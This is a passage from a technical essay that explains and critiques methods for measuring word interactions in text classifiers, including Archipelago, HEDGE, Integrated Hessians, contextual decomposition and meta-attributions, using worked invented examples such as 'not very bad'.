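| not + very | −1 | 2.6 | 0 |

The two versions of the joint effect can have opposite signs. "Very bad" by itself lowers the logit by 3, but adding it to "not", which has a logit of −1, raises the logit by 1.6. The gap of 4.6 is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all groups with words both inside and outside the pair, mostly the coefficient of 4 for "not" and "bad". So the removal version includes the phrase's interactions with the rest of the text, which the keeping version leaves out.

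The last row of the table shows a joint effect without an interaction. "Not" and "very" together lower the logit by 1, but "not" alone lowers it by the same amount. So a large joint effect is not evidence that a model treats a phrase as a unit.

### Archipelago

Archipelago, the method Tsang and colleagues introduced with the phrase "not very bad", computes both the joint effect of a phrase and the interaction inside it. Its ArchDetect component looks for words that interact, and its ArchAttribute component scores the resulting groups by their joint effect, v(S) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty text.

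ArchDetect takes the mixed difference for a pair in only two contexts, one with all the other words kept and one with all of them removed. It squares both results and averages them:

score(i, j) = ½ · (D(ij, all others kept)² + D(ij, all others removed)²)

For "not" and "bad", this is (4.6² + 4²)/2 = 18.58. For "very" and "bad", it is (0.4² + 1²)/2 = 0.58, and for "not" and "very", it is (0.6² + 0²)/2 = 0.18.

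Squaring stops opposite interactions from cancelling. In the three-word XOR of the previous section, each pair's mixed differences of −2 and +2 average to zero, but ArchDetect gives every pair a score of 4. Squaring also removes the sign, so the scores 18.58 and 0.58 alone don't show that "not" and "bad" raise the output beyond the sum of their effects while "very" and "bad" lower it. It also exaggerates relative differences in size. The Shapley interactions of these two pairs differ in size by a factor of about 6, but their ArchDetect scores differ by a factor of 32.

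ArchDetect uses only two contexts, so it needs few model runs. For p words, it runs the model on the full text, the empty text, every text with one word kept or one word missing, and every text with two words kept or two missing. That is 2 + 2p + p(p − 1), or p² + p + 2 runs. A thirty-word sentence needs 932 runs, compared with about a billion to test every subset. For five words or fewer, these texts include every subset, so ArchDetect saves no runs.

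After scoring the pairs, Archipelago merges high-scoring pairs that share a word, and repeats this until no two groups share a word. If the analyst keeps only the top pair in the invented example, the groups are "not" with "bad", and "very" alone. ArchAttribute scores them 1 and 0, which sum to 1, but the output is 0.6. Tsang and colleagues prove that ArchAttribute's scores sum to the output when the final groups do not interact with each other. Here "very" still interacts with the other two words, which accounts for the −0.4 difference.

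To satisfy the condition, the analyst would have to merge every pair with a nonzero score. In the invented example, this puts all three words in one group with a score of 0.6, which only repeats the classifier's output. A reviewer of Tsang and colleagues for the NeurIPS conference expected the same of trained networks, since realistic models probably have some interaction between every pair of words. The reviewer asked how to choose the threshold, and in the conference's summary of the reviews, Tsang and colleagues were told to discuss it. In the example, any threshold from 0.58 up to just below 18.58 gives the groups above, and any lower threshold gives a single group and no explanation. For some of their sentiment illustrations, Tsang and colleagues merge the three highest-scoring pairs, so at most six words of a sentence are grouped.

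### What two contexts can miss

Two contexts are enough only if the words of the text do not interact with the blanks that replace removed words. Tsang and colleagues state this as an assumption. If it holds, contexts that mix words and blanks add no information. The invented phrase is too short to test the assumption, because with three words each pair has only the two contexts that ArchDetect uses. The reviewer who asked about the threshold also doubted that such a neutral replacement is easy to find for deep networks, and asked whether anyone could measure how well the assumption holds.

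The same reviewer gave a counterexample. Suppose a function of ten features returns 1 if exactly five of them are on, and 0 otherwise. All ten features interact. With four of the other eight features on, the mixed difference for any pair is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. However, ArchDetect runs the function only with zero, one, two, eight, nine and ten features on. The function returns 0 each time, so every pair scores zero and Archipelago never forms the group.

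A similar rule is plausible in text. A toxicity detector might flag a comment once it contains at least three of five mild insults. In a comment that contains all five, the mixed difference for any two insults is zero, both when the other three are absent and when they are all present. ArchDetect then finds no interactions, and ArchAttribute scores each insult alone, at zero. Archipelago therefore leaves the whole change in output, from 0 to 1, unattributed. The Shapley interaction is also zero for these pairs, as it is for any majority function of three or more words, but each insult would still have a Shapley value of 1/5.

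Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on four synthetic functions with known interactions. They measured AUC, the probability that an interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one, so guessing scores 0.5. ArchDetect scored 1.0 on all four functions, while rival detectors scored about 0.5 on three of them. But the interactions in those three functions appear in exactly the contexts that ArchDetect examines. For example, a term might switch on only when twenty particular features are all present. When testing a pair of those features, a detector that draws random contexts, keeping half of the features on average, will find the other eighteen all present about once in 262,000 tries, whereas ArchDetect finds them in its first context.

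Random contexts work better than ArchDetect's on the reviewer's function. About 71% of them give a nonzero mixed difference, while neither of ArchDetect's two contexts does. So the perfect scores show that ArchDetect finds interactions that are visible when everything is present or everything is absent. They aren't evidence that interactions in real text models are visible in those two contexts.

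### Which of the two numbers to show

Tsang and colleagues argue that people can't read non-additivity as an attribution. In their example, the words "bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction, and a positive score for two negative words in a sentiment chart will confuse readers. The joint effect of the two words is negative, as a reader would expect.

They back this up with an axiom called set attribution. If a model is a sum of separate functions, each using its own group of features, then the score for each group should be the value of its function. One of their examples is

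f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x3 + 1) + ReLU(x2) + 1

Here x1 and x3 form a group, and its score should be ReLU(x1 + x3 + 1). Take x1 = x3 = 1, and replace each removed feature with −0.5, so that the group contributes nothing when both are removed. The joint effect is 3 − 0 = 3, as the axiom requires, but the mixed difference is 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.

A measure of non-additivity should be zero here, though, because between these four points x1 and x3 each add 1.5 regardless of the other. The axiom describes what a joint effect should look like, so we can't use it to decide whether the joint effect is the right thing to report. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Tsang and colleagues complained that neither the paper nor earlier work had shown what goes wrong for users when a method breaks such axioms.

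Better labelling would fix most of the sign problem. A label such as "Together these words raise the score by 4 more than they do separately" is hard to misread. The joint effect also cannot distinguish a phrase with its own meaning from a string of words whose effects add up, and labelling does not fix that. Users need the interaction to tell whether a classifier has learned negation, and the joint effect to tell which part of a review made it negative.

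### What phrase labels test

The second test of Archipelago used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences parsed into phrases, with human sentiment ratings for every phrase. Tsang and colleagues used several methods to score phrases for a BERT classifier, then correlated the scores with the ratings.

| Method | Correlation with phrase ratings |
| --- | --- |
| ArchAttribute | 0.836 |
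| Shapley-Taylor | 0.286 |
| Shapley interaction | −0.018 |

These figures cover only the highest and lowest tenths of each method's scores. Leaving out the middle usually raises a correlation, so 0.836 is not comparable with results that use all phrases.

The larger problem is that the ratings measure joint effects rather than interactions. A person who rates "very bad" is rating the sentiment of the whole phrase, not how much it differs from the sum of its words. If a classifier only added up word scores, its joint effects would still match the ratings of most phrases fairly well, but its interactions would all correctly be zero. A correct interaction index might therefore have a correlation near zero with the ratings, so such a correlation doesn't show that the Shapley interaction index failed to measure interactions.

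The same treebank could provide a fairer test. An analyst could subtract the ratings of a phrase's parts from the rating of the whole phrase to get a human estimate of non-additivity, then correlate interaction scores with that estimate.

Even for joint effects, agreement with the ratings depends both on whether the classifier judges the phrase as people do and on whether the score describes the classifier accurately. A NeurIPS reviewer of Tsang and colleagues objected that a model can reach a prediction for reasons that people would not give, in which case a faithful explanation would disagree with the ratings. In a later master's thesis, Ballestero Ribó applied a phrase-level method to a BERT hate-speech detector and compared it with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The phrase-level method's word scores looked the most plausible by human standards, but they were less faithful to the model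 than those of the other two.

### Sampling and occlusion

ArchAttribute measures a phrase with the rest of the text blanked out. Occlusion, an older method, replaces the phrase with padding and leaves everything else in place, so it gives the removal version of the joint effect. This can produce misleading scores, as Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) describe in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. In a negative sentence that contains "not interesting", occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score because the sentence becomes less negative without it.

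The problem gets worse when an analyst computes an interaction from such scores by subtracting the scores of the parts from the score of the combined phrase. In the invented example, removing "not" from the full phrase lowers the model's output by 3.6, removing "bad" lowers it by 1.6, and removing both lowers it by 0.6. The surplus is 0.6 − 3.6 − 1.6 = −4.6, which is the mixed difference with the wrong sign. Removing either word alone destroys the interaction between them, so the sum of the single scores counts it twice.

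Jin and colleagues therefore require that the score for a phrase should not depend on the words that happen to surround it. They call this context independence. They also require non-additivity, meaning that the score of a phrase need not be the sum of the scores of its words. Their method, sampling and occlusion, takes these steps for each phrase:

1. Mask the words next to the phrase, ten of them in the main experiments.
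2. Have a language model fill the gaps with other words, 20 times.
3. For each of the 20 texts, run the classifier with the phrase and then with padding in its place.
4. Average the 20 differences.

This takes 40 classifier runs per phrase. In the paper's example, the score for "very" in "The film is very interesting" comes from sentences that keep "very" but have different words next to it.

The result is a joint effect, but it differs from both of those in the table above. It is an average over other sentences that could contain the phrase, and Jin and colleagues accept that this makes it a global explanation, one about the model's general behaviour. The language model also conditions on the phrase when it fills the gaps, so the score for "not" includes the effect of the words that usually follow "not". If those words are often negative, the score for "not" alone already contains some of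 the negation. The surplus for "not bad" then measures how far the phrase departs from that average, not from "not" and "bad" in isolation. It isn't a mixed difference of any single value function, because each of the three scores uses its own sampled contexts.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on a BERT classifier and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. They too measured correlation with the SST phrase ratings, but over all phrases. They included a simple baseline called direct feed, which gives the classifier the phrase by itself and uses the output as the score.

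| Method | BERT | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Direct feed | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |

For the LSTM, sampling and occlusion did better than plain occlusion but only about as well as direct feed. For BERT, it did much better than both, and replacing neighbouring words with sampled ones also worked much better than replacing them with padding. The correlation rose as the method resampled more neighbours and then levelled off, which fits the idea that words mostly interact with others nearby.

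Direct feed is close to ArchAttribute, since both run the model on the phrase alone. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the usual sentences and also on single words with their labels reversed. The network was as accurate on full sentences as before, but direct feed's correlation with the general sentiment of words, as estimated by a linear model, fell from 0.68 to −0.38, and its correlation with the phrase ratings fell from 0.56 to 0.09. For sampling and occlusion, the same two correlations stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. Nobody trains classifiers this way in practice, but the experiment shows that a model's behaviour on isolated phrases can be unrelated to its behaviour on sentences.

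The method outputs a hierarchical explanation, a tree in which every phrase has its own score. For SST sentences, the tree is the treebank's parse, and it can show, for example, that BERT treats "a breath of fresh air" as positive inside a negative review. Where no parse is available, Jin and colleagues build the tree from the bottom up by clustering. For an LSTM that identifies relations between people, this revealed "a sister" followed by a person's name as a pattern for siblings. The scores in both kinds of tree are joint effects, so a reader who wants the interaction has to subtract the children's scores from the parent's.

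### HEDGE: cutting at the weakest interaction

HEDGE (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*) builds a tree of text spans from the top down. It starts with the whole text as one span. For every possible cut, it computes the interaction between the two parts the cut would create, then cuts where that interaction is weakest. It repeats this until every word stands alone, which takes n − 1 cuts for n words.

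HEDGE measures interaction with the Shapley interaction index, using spans in place of words. It scores the probability of the predicted label and replaces removed words with padding. To save time, it varies only the m spans nearest to the cut. In the experiments m is 2, so a cut has at most four contexts and needs at most 16 runs. More distant spans are always padded, so a distant "not" can affect a cut only while it is still part of one of the two halves or a neighbouring span.

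HEDGE also gives each span an importance score, based on the model's output on that span alone. The score is the probability of the predicted label minus the highest probability of any other label. With two labels, this is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the predicted label. The score is close to the joint effect in the keeping version, but HEDGE doesn't subtract the score of an empty text. If a classifier leans positive on pure padding, every neutral span will therefore look positive.

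The invented phrase "not very bad" can first be split in two ways, into "not" and "very bad" or into "not very" and "bad". The probabilities are 0.65 for the full phrase, 0.50 for the empty text, 0.27 for "not" and for "not very", 0.12 for "bad" and 0.05 for "very bad".

| First cut (invented example) | Interaction of the halves | Importance of the halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not / very bad | 0.65 − 0.27 − 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.83 | −0.46 and −0.91 |
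| not very / bad | 0.65 − 0.27 − 0.12 + 0.50 = 0.76 | −0.46 and −0.76 |

HEDGE makes the second cut, so its tree contains "not very", which has almost no meaning of its own here, and never contains "very bad". The whole phrase has an importance of 0.29 although both halves are clearly negative, so a reader can see that the halves interact. But the tree can't show that the interaction is between "not" and "bad", because a span has to be continuous and "very" separates them.

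### Signed scores and redundant words

Chen and colleagues describe their rule as finding the weakest interaction, but their published equation minimises the signed score, not its absolute value. The rule therefore selects a strongly negative interaction over one near zero. Redundant words have negative interactions with respect to the predicted label, because the second word adds less when the first is already present.

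In a second invented example, a classifier is given "dreadful awful film" and predicts the negative label. The probability of that label is 0.5 for an empty text or for "film" alone, 0.9 if one of the two adjectives is present, and 0.95 if both are. Adding "film" never changes the probability. The interaction across a cut between the adjectives is 0.95 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.35, and across a cut before "film" it is 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. HEDGE separates the two adjectives and keeps "awful film" as a phrase, although "awful" and "film" do not interact. With an absolute value in the equation, it would separate "film" first and keep together the two adjectives, which do interact.

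Real classifiers have such pairs. Tsai and colleagues found an interaction of 0.357 between "appalling" and "waste" in an unfavourable review, which becomes −0.357 for the probability of the negative label. If the two words were neighbours, a signed rule would tend to split them early.

Phrases that count against the prediction have the same problem. If a review is negative overall but contains "not bad", the interaction between these two words lowers the probability of the predicted label. Because this interaction is strongly negative, HEDGE will tend to split the phrase, even though it may be the most interesting one in the text. A HEDGE tree therefore reliably keeps words together only if they support the prediction more strongly together than apart. That may be what a user wants, but an early split in the tree does not show that two words are independent.

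### The tests of HEDGE

Chen and colleagues ran HEDGE on an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT, using short reviews from SST and longer ones from the film site IMDB. In their first test, they deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how much the probability of the predicted label fell. HEDGE had the largest average drop in all six combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on SST, the drop was 0.479, compared with 0.464 for leaving out one word at a time and 0.134 for LIME. For BERT on IMDB, it was 0.411, compared with 0.355 for sampled Shapley values.

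These results don't depend on the interactions. The test uses single words, and HEDGE scores a single word by running the classifier on that word alone. The order of the cuts doesn't affect that score, so any other tree, even a random one, would have produced the same numbers. Chen and colleagues accurately present the test as an evaluation of the importance score, but it doesn't test the rule for cutting.

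The cohesion score measures the interactions between words in a span. It is computed by removing the words of the most important span in the tree and reinserting them one by one at random positions in the text. The score is the average drop in the predicted label's probability over 100 such shuffles. The comparison method was ACD, which builds a tree from the bottom up using contextual decomposition, a method that splits a network's internal activations.

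| Cohesion score | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| ACD, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| HEDGE, convolutional network | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |

HEDGE scores higher than ACD, but by at most 0.012, and all the scores for the two older networks are small. BERT's scores are much higher. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT makes more use of context, which seems plausible, but shuffling measures sensitivity to word order, not non-additivity. A classifier that ignores word order could have a strong interaction between "not" and "bad" wherever they appear, yet its cohesion score would be zero. Conversely, scattering any five words across a sentence damages its grammar, and the experiment doesn't compare its spans with random ones of the same length.

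In the human test, nine people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the top-scoring word or phrase (at most five words) from each explanation and guessed whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative. For the LSTM on 100 IMDB reviews, guesses based on HEDGE matched the model's prediction 89% of the time, compared with 85% for LIME, 82% for leaving out one word and 68% for ACD. For BERT, guesses based on HEDGE matched only 75% of the time. A phrase with a clear sentiment is easy to guess from whether or not its words interact, so this is another test of joint effects.

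The individual examples are better evidence about interactions, although there are few of them. In one favourable review, HEDGE identified "not a bad" as a key phrase for BERT, which classified the review correctly. The LSTM classified the same review as negative, and its tree showed "bad" lowering the prediction, with no sign of the negation. Another pair of trees showed the same difference for "never" and "fails". For "a waste of good performance", the tree isolated "waste of good", where "waste" reverses the effect of "of good".

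A version of HEDGE that merges spans from the bottom up linked "waste" and "good" only at the last step. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of spans. Every word starts as its own span, so the interaction estimates have larger errors, and an early wrong merge affects all the later ones. HEDGE itself splits the text from the top down, which avoids starting with so many spans, but it can't undo an early split either.

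## Interactions from derivatives and internal activations

All the scores so far use only the number that the classifier returns for each altered text. An analyst with access to the network can also compute derivatives of the output, or trace a phrase through the activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. A single backward calculation gives the derivatives for every word, and tracing a phrase doesn't require removing any words. But the resulting scores depend on a baseline, or on rules for dividing up activations, that readers of the scores rarely see.

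### The Hessian entry for two inputs

A network receives each word as an embedding, a list of numbers, so its output f has derivatives with respect to those numbers. Suppose for now that each word is a single number. The derivative ∂f/∂x1 is the rate at which the output changes with x1, and the second derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2 is how fast that rate changes with x2. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives. If x1 and x2 don't interact, their Hessian entry is zero everywhere. The mixed difference is the integral of this entry over the rectangle between the removed and actual values of the two inputs, so the entry measures non-additivity at a point and the mixed difference measures it over the whole rectangle.

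*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) uses two versions of the score. One squares the Hessian entry, which drops the sign, and the other multiplies it by the two inputs. For f = x1·x2, the entry is 1, so multiplying by the inputs gives x1·x2, the same as the mixed difference from a zero baseline. For f = x1·x2², the second version gives 2·x1·x2², twice the mixed difference, because it uses the curvature at one point for the whole rectangle between the baseline and the input.

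When the output is saturated, the Hessian entry is close to zero even if the inputs interact strongly. For example, if a probability is the logistic function of x1 + x2 and both inputs are 5, the output is 0.99995 and the Hessian entry is about −0.00005. Either input alone gives 0.993, so the second adds almost nothing to the first, and the mixed difference from zero is −0.49. The Hessian misses this interaction because the curve is flat at the input, and the bend that causes the interaction is closer to zero. Janizek and colleagues point out that the output of the "exclusive or" network from the first section is saturated at every data point, so the Hessian shows no interactions.

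Networks built only from linear layers and ReLU have a worse problem because their output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Every second derivative is zero except on the creases, where it doesn't exist. For ReLU(x1 + x2) at x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, the mixed difference from zero is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1, but the Hessian entry is 0. Transformers are less affected because their attention layers multiply activations together, which makes the output curved.

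### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues avoid saturation by collecting second derivatives along a path. They start from Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the actual input x and adds up the derivatives along the way:

φ(i) = Δi · ∫ f_i(b + αΔ) dα

Here Δ = x − b, f_i is the derivative of f with respect to input i, and α runs from 0 to 1. The scores sum to f(x) − f(b). Each score φ(i) is a function of the input, so Integrated Gradients can be applied to it too. The interaction score Γ(i, j) is the Integrated Gradients score of input j for the function φ(i).

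To compute it, differentiate φ(i) with respect to x_j. Moving x_j by one unit moves the point at position α by only α units, so a factor of α appears next to the second derivative f_ij. Then apply the outer integral, with β as the position along the path. At position β, the factor Δi has shrunk to βΔi. The result for two different inputs is

Γ(i, j) = Δi · Δj · ∫∫ αβ · f_ij(b + αβΔ) dα dβ

The score for an input paired with itself has an additional first-derivative term, Δi · ∫∫ f_i(b + αβΔ) dα dβ. The scores for all ordered pairs, including each input with itself, sum to f(x) − f(b). The integrand depends on α and β only through their product t, so the double integral reduces to a single integral over t in which f_ij has weight −t·ln t. This weight is largest about 37% of the way along the path and zero at both ends, so the curvature at the text itself has no influence on the score.

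For f = x1·x2 with a zero baseline, the second derivative is 1 and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ(1, 2) and Γ(2, 1) are both x1·x2/4. The first-derivative term also gives each input x1·x2/4 for itself. With x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the output is 6 and all four scores are 1.5. Γ(1, 2) and Γ(2, 1) add up to 3, although the mixed difference is 6 and neither input changes the output on its own.

Janizek and colleagues interpret Γ(i, i) as the main effect of input i. That is correct for an input with no interactions, but in this example the main effects are zero. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, describe this as interaction leaking into individual terms, and say it happens because the method varies both inputs together. For a product of r inputs, the share that leaks is 1/r, which is half for a pair and a third for three.

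The leak can change the sign of a word's score. Suppose the invented classifier for "not very bad" also accepts words at partial strength and multiplies each Möbius coefficient by the strengths of the words in its subset.

| Invented example | not | very | bad | not + bad | very + bad | not + very | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Hessians, both directions added | 0.07 | −0.18 | −1.18 | 2.13 | −0.37 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
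| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 4.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Integrated Hessians gives "not" a slightly positive term of its own, even though "not" alone lowers the logit by 1. Its pair scores have the right signs but are about half to two thirds the size of the Shapley-Taylor scores.

### Smoothing the creases

Integrating along a path doesn't help if the second derivative is zero along the whole path. For ReLU networks, Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^(sx))/s, after training (the paper prints the exponent with a minus sign). Softplus smooths ReLU's corner at zero and follows ReLU more closely as s increases. They cite a proof that the replacement barely changes the outputs or the word scores.

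Interaction scores are more sensitive to the smoothing. For ReLU(x1 + x2) at x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, the crease passes through the zero baseline, and the straight path leaves it immediately. Γ(1, 2) is about −0.23 with s = 10 and about −0.05 with s = 100. It approaches zero as softplus approaches ReLU, although the mixed difference stays at −1. Integrated Hessians can only capture curvature along the path, and here the amount of curvature depends on the smoothing.

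The integral needs fewer points when s is small. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of points that grows with s². They find that fewer than 300 points are usually enough for the scores to sum approximately to the change in output.

### From embedding dimensions to words

DistilBERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions per token, so two tokens have about 590,000 pairs of dimensions between them. Janizek and colleagues compute a score for each pair of embedding dimensions, then sum these to get one score per pair of tokens. Positive and negative scores can cancel in this sum. Interactions between two dimensions of the same token count towards that token's own term.

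The baseline for text is the embedding of the padding token. The points between this baseline and the input are mixtures of word and padding embeddings that no actual text would produce. A different baseline can give different scores. DistilBERT needs no softplus because its activation function is already smooth.

The text experiment used a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, with 91% accuracy, and a convolutional network with 82%. Besides the "not bad" comparison from the first section, Janizek and colleagues show a positive interaction in "painfully funny", although "painfully" has a negative score on its own. They also gradually lengthened "a bad movie" to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". "Movie" interacted negatively with each adjective, while the adjectives interacted positively with each other. Confidence in the negative label rose only from 99.81% to 99.84%, so each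 added adjective could contribute very little. The interactions plausibly reflect this saturation, but all the examples are selected sentences without a known correct answer.

The quantitative evidence comes from synthetic data. Janizek and colleagues trained small networks on sums of known pairwise terms over five features. The table shows how well each method's scores ranked the true contributions in individual samples.

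| Rank correlation with the true terms | Products | Minimum and maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Exact Shapley interactions | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Hessian | 0.008 | −0.086 |

The Hessian's low score on products is probably an artefact. For a term such as 10·x1·x2, the Hessian entry is 10 in every sample, while the contribution varies with the inputs. Multiplying the entry by the inputs should have recovered the contribution almost perfectly. The second column is also hard to interpret, because the maximum of two numbers has main effects as well as an interaction. A correct interaction score therefore shouldn't match the whole term, which may be why even the exact Shapley interactions did poorly.

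### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in 2018 for LSTMs, divides the activations that a text produces, whereas derivatives describe what would happen if the input changed. It splits every activation h into a sum p + r, where p is the part due to a chosen phrase and r is the rest. At the embedding layer, the phrase's own words go into p and all other words into r. The analyst carries both parts through the network, layer by layer, until the logit is also split in two. The phrase's part of the logit is its score.

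Linear layers cause no difficulty, since W(p + r) = Wp + Wr. A bias, the constant that most layers add, belongs to neither part, and the analyst needs a rule for dividing it. Nonlinear layers need a rule too. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 2 from the phrase and −1 from the rest, so that its output is ReLU(1) = 1. At least three divisions of this output are reasonable:

| Rule | Phrase | Rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
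| Apply ReLU to the phrase's part alone | 2 | −1 |
| Add the phrase last: ReLU(1) − ReLU(−1) | 1 | 0 |
| Average the two | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Each row sums to 1, so the network's output can't decide between them. The same problem arises where an LSTM multiplies two activations:

(p1 + r1)(p2 + r2) = p1·p2 + p1·r2 + r1·p2 + r1·r2

The two middle terms are interactions between the phrase and its context. If they are assigned to the rest, the phrase's part is what this unit would output if only the phrase were present. If they are assigned to the phrase, its part is how much the unit's output would fall if the phrase were removed. These are the keeping and removing versions of the joint effect from the previous section, and the choice between them must now be made at every unit.

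The score that contextual decomposition gives "not bad" is a joint effect, not an interaction. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), by Singh, Murdoch and Yu, is the bottom-up tree method from the comparison with HEDGE. It extends contextual decomposition to feed-forward and convolutional networks. Jumelet and Zuidema note that the extensions of contextual decomposition allow only contiguous groups. They therefore have the same difficulty as HEDGE with "not" and "bad" in "not very bad".

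The main advantage is that the network never has to process a text with missing words. However, some rules still evaluate a unit on a value it never received, as when ReLU is applied to 2 in the first row of the table. Janizek and colleagues raise the more basic objection that two networks computing the same function can get different scores because of how the method divides the bias. Integrated Hessians depends only on the function and its derivatives, so it doesn't have this problem. On the synthetic data, contextual decomposition had rank correlations of 0.002 and 0.000. The developers of a competing method reported these figures, and they also wrote in 2020 that applying contextual decomposition to self-attention was not straightforward.

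### Scores with a direction

Mixed differences and Integrated Hessians give a pair of words the same score in either order. Some researchers want two scores per pair, since "very" may depend on "funny" for its effect more than "funny" depends on "very". Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, use this example to motivate a directed score that needs only the model's outputs. To measure the effect of word i in the presence of word j, they consider every order of the words in which j comes before i. For each order, they compute how much j changes the effect of i, given the other words before i. They then average the results over all these orders.

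In the invented phrase, "bad" comes before "not" in three orders, and "very" also comes before "not" in two of them, so the score is (4 + 4.6 + 4.6)/3 = 4.4. The three orders with "not" before "bad" give the same score for the reverse direction. For two single words, the exact score is always the same in both directions, because the change in the effect of i due to j is the mixed difference, which is symmetric, and its weight depends only on the number of other words in the context.

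Lu and colleagues nevertheless report differences. In "you might not buy the ideas", which BERT classified as negative, "might" affected "not" more than "not" affected "might". They estimated the scores from 500 samples, so the difference must come from sampling error or from a detail of the computation that isn't in the definition.

Their main test converts the pair scores into a ranking of single words with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the nodes of a network by their incoming links, and then deletes the top 20% of words. On short film reviews, this lowered BERT's probability for the predicted label by 0.193 with their best variant and by at most 0.106 with five other interaction methods. Since the exact scores have no direction, the improvement is not evidence that direction matters. The comparison also seems unfair to the other methods. The drop with HEDGE was 0.065 here, but its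 developers reported a drop of 0.479 after deleting 20% of words from BERT's film reviews, using HEDGE's own word scores instead of PageRank. The two experiments used separately trained models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses asymmetric interactions to analyse errors in Shapley values, and argues that symmetric scores hide imbalances between words.

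### Meta-attributions

Baniecki and colleagues instead measure how much word j changes the score that an attribution method gives to word i. They keep i in the text, add the other words in every possible order, and recompute i's score after each addition. The meta-attribution from j to i is the average change in i's score when j is added. The individual effect of i is its score when it is the only word left in the text. The individual effect and the meta-attributions from all other words add up to i's original score.

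If the attribution method is the Shapley value, each direction gets half the order-2 Shapley-Taylor score. In the invented example, this explains the equal scores of −0.3 for "very" and "bad":

| Invented example | Alone | Due to "not" | Due to "very" | Due to "bad" | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | −1 | – | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| very | 0 | 0.1 | – | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| bad | −2 | 2.1 | −0.4 | – | −0.3 |

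"Very" gets its score almost entirely from "bad", while "bad" is strongly negative by itself and "not" cancels most of that.

The effect of one input on another's attribution can differ from the reverse effect only when the attribution method uses more than the model's outputs on partial texts. For f = x1 + x1·x2², let I be the interaction term x1·x2². Multiplying gradients by inputs gives an effect of I from x2 on x1, and 2I in the other direction. Integrated Gradients gives I/3 and 2I/3, and the Shapley value gives I/2 both ways. The asymmetry in this example comes from the exponent of x2 and the choice of attribution method, so it isn't evidence that one input modifies the other in any linguistic sense.

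For language models, Baniecki and colleagues use AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for attention layers. Relevance propagation passes the output value backwards through the model, and each unit divides its share among its inputs by a fixed rule. Sarpong and Commey list this rule among the choices that define an attribution method. The combined method, Meta-AttnLRP, recomputes AttnLRP on many partial prompts, so it depends on both the propagation rule and what replaces the masked tokens.

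Baniecki and colleagues first tried it on a transformer with 760 parameters that adds and subtracts small integers. When the model subtracted −5, the minus sign changed the attribution of −5 by +5.38, while −5 changed the attribution of the minus sign by −1.95.

### Eight Gemma 3 models

The larger experiment used Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, each in a pre-trained and an instruction-tuned version. Baniecki and colleagues wrote 21 prompts and marked two to four interacting pairs of tokens in each, such as "not bad" in a travel review and "negative four" in an arithmetic question. They averaged each prompt's scores over up to 100 generated tokens and measured recall, the share of marked pairs that rank among the highest-scoring pairs, at cut-offs of up to 15%.

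Meta-AttnLRP scored each pair by the larger of its two directed scores, ignoring the sign. The comparison method added the two AttnLRP scores and then dropped the sign. The paper shows recall only as curves, without exact values. Baniecki and colleagues found no significant differences between model sizes. They attribute the differences between the two versions to pre-trained models not understanding some of the prompts.

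The test favours Meta-AttnLRP in several ways. If two words have large AttnLRP scores of opposite sign, adding them gives a number near zero, and the pair drops to the bottom of the ranking. Baniecki and colleagues chose this deliberately, because word scores cannot show an interaction in such cases, but adding the magnitudes would have made the comparison method stronger. Meta-AttnLRP also benefits by chance from using the larger of each pair's two directed scores. If that score is ranked against all individual directed scores, as the description suggests, independent random scores would put about 28% of marked pairs in the top 15%. The chance level for the comparison method is 15%, because it has only one score per pair.

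Using the larger score also discards the direction, so the recall curves can't show whether the directed scores are right. The evidence for direction is a few examples, such as a radiology prompt in which "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", while removing "pulmonary" would have raised the attribution of "embolism". Baniecki and colleagues call the language analysis a qualitative showcase and say a rigorous comparison would also need to measure faithfulness, for instance by inserting and deleting pairs of tokens.

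## How the score depends on the output measured and the units of text

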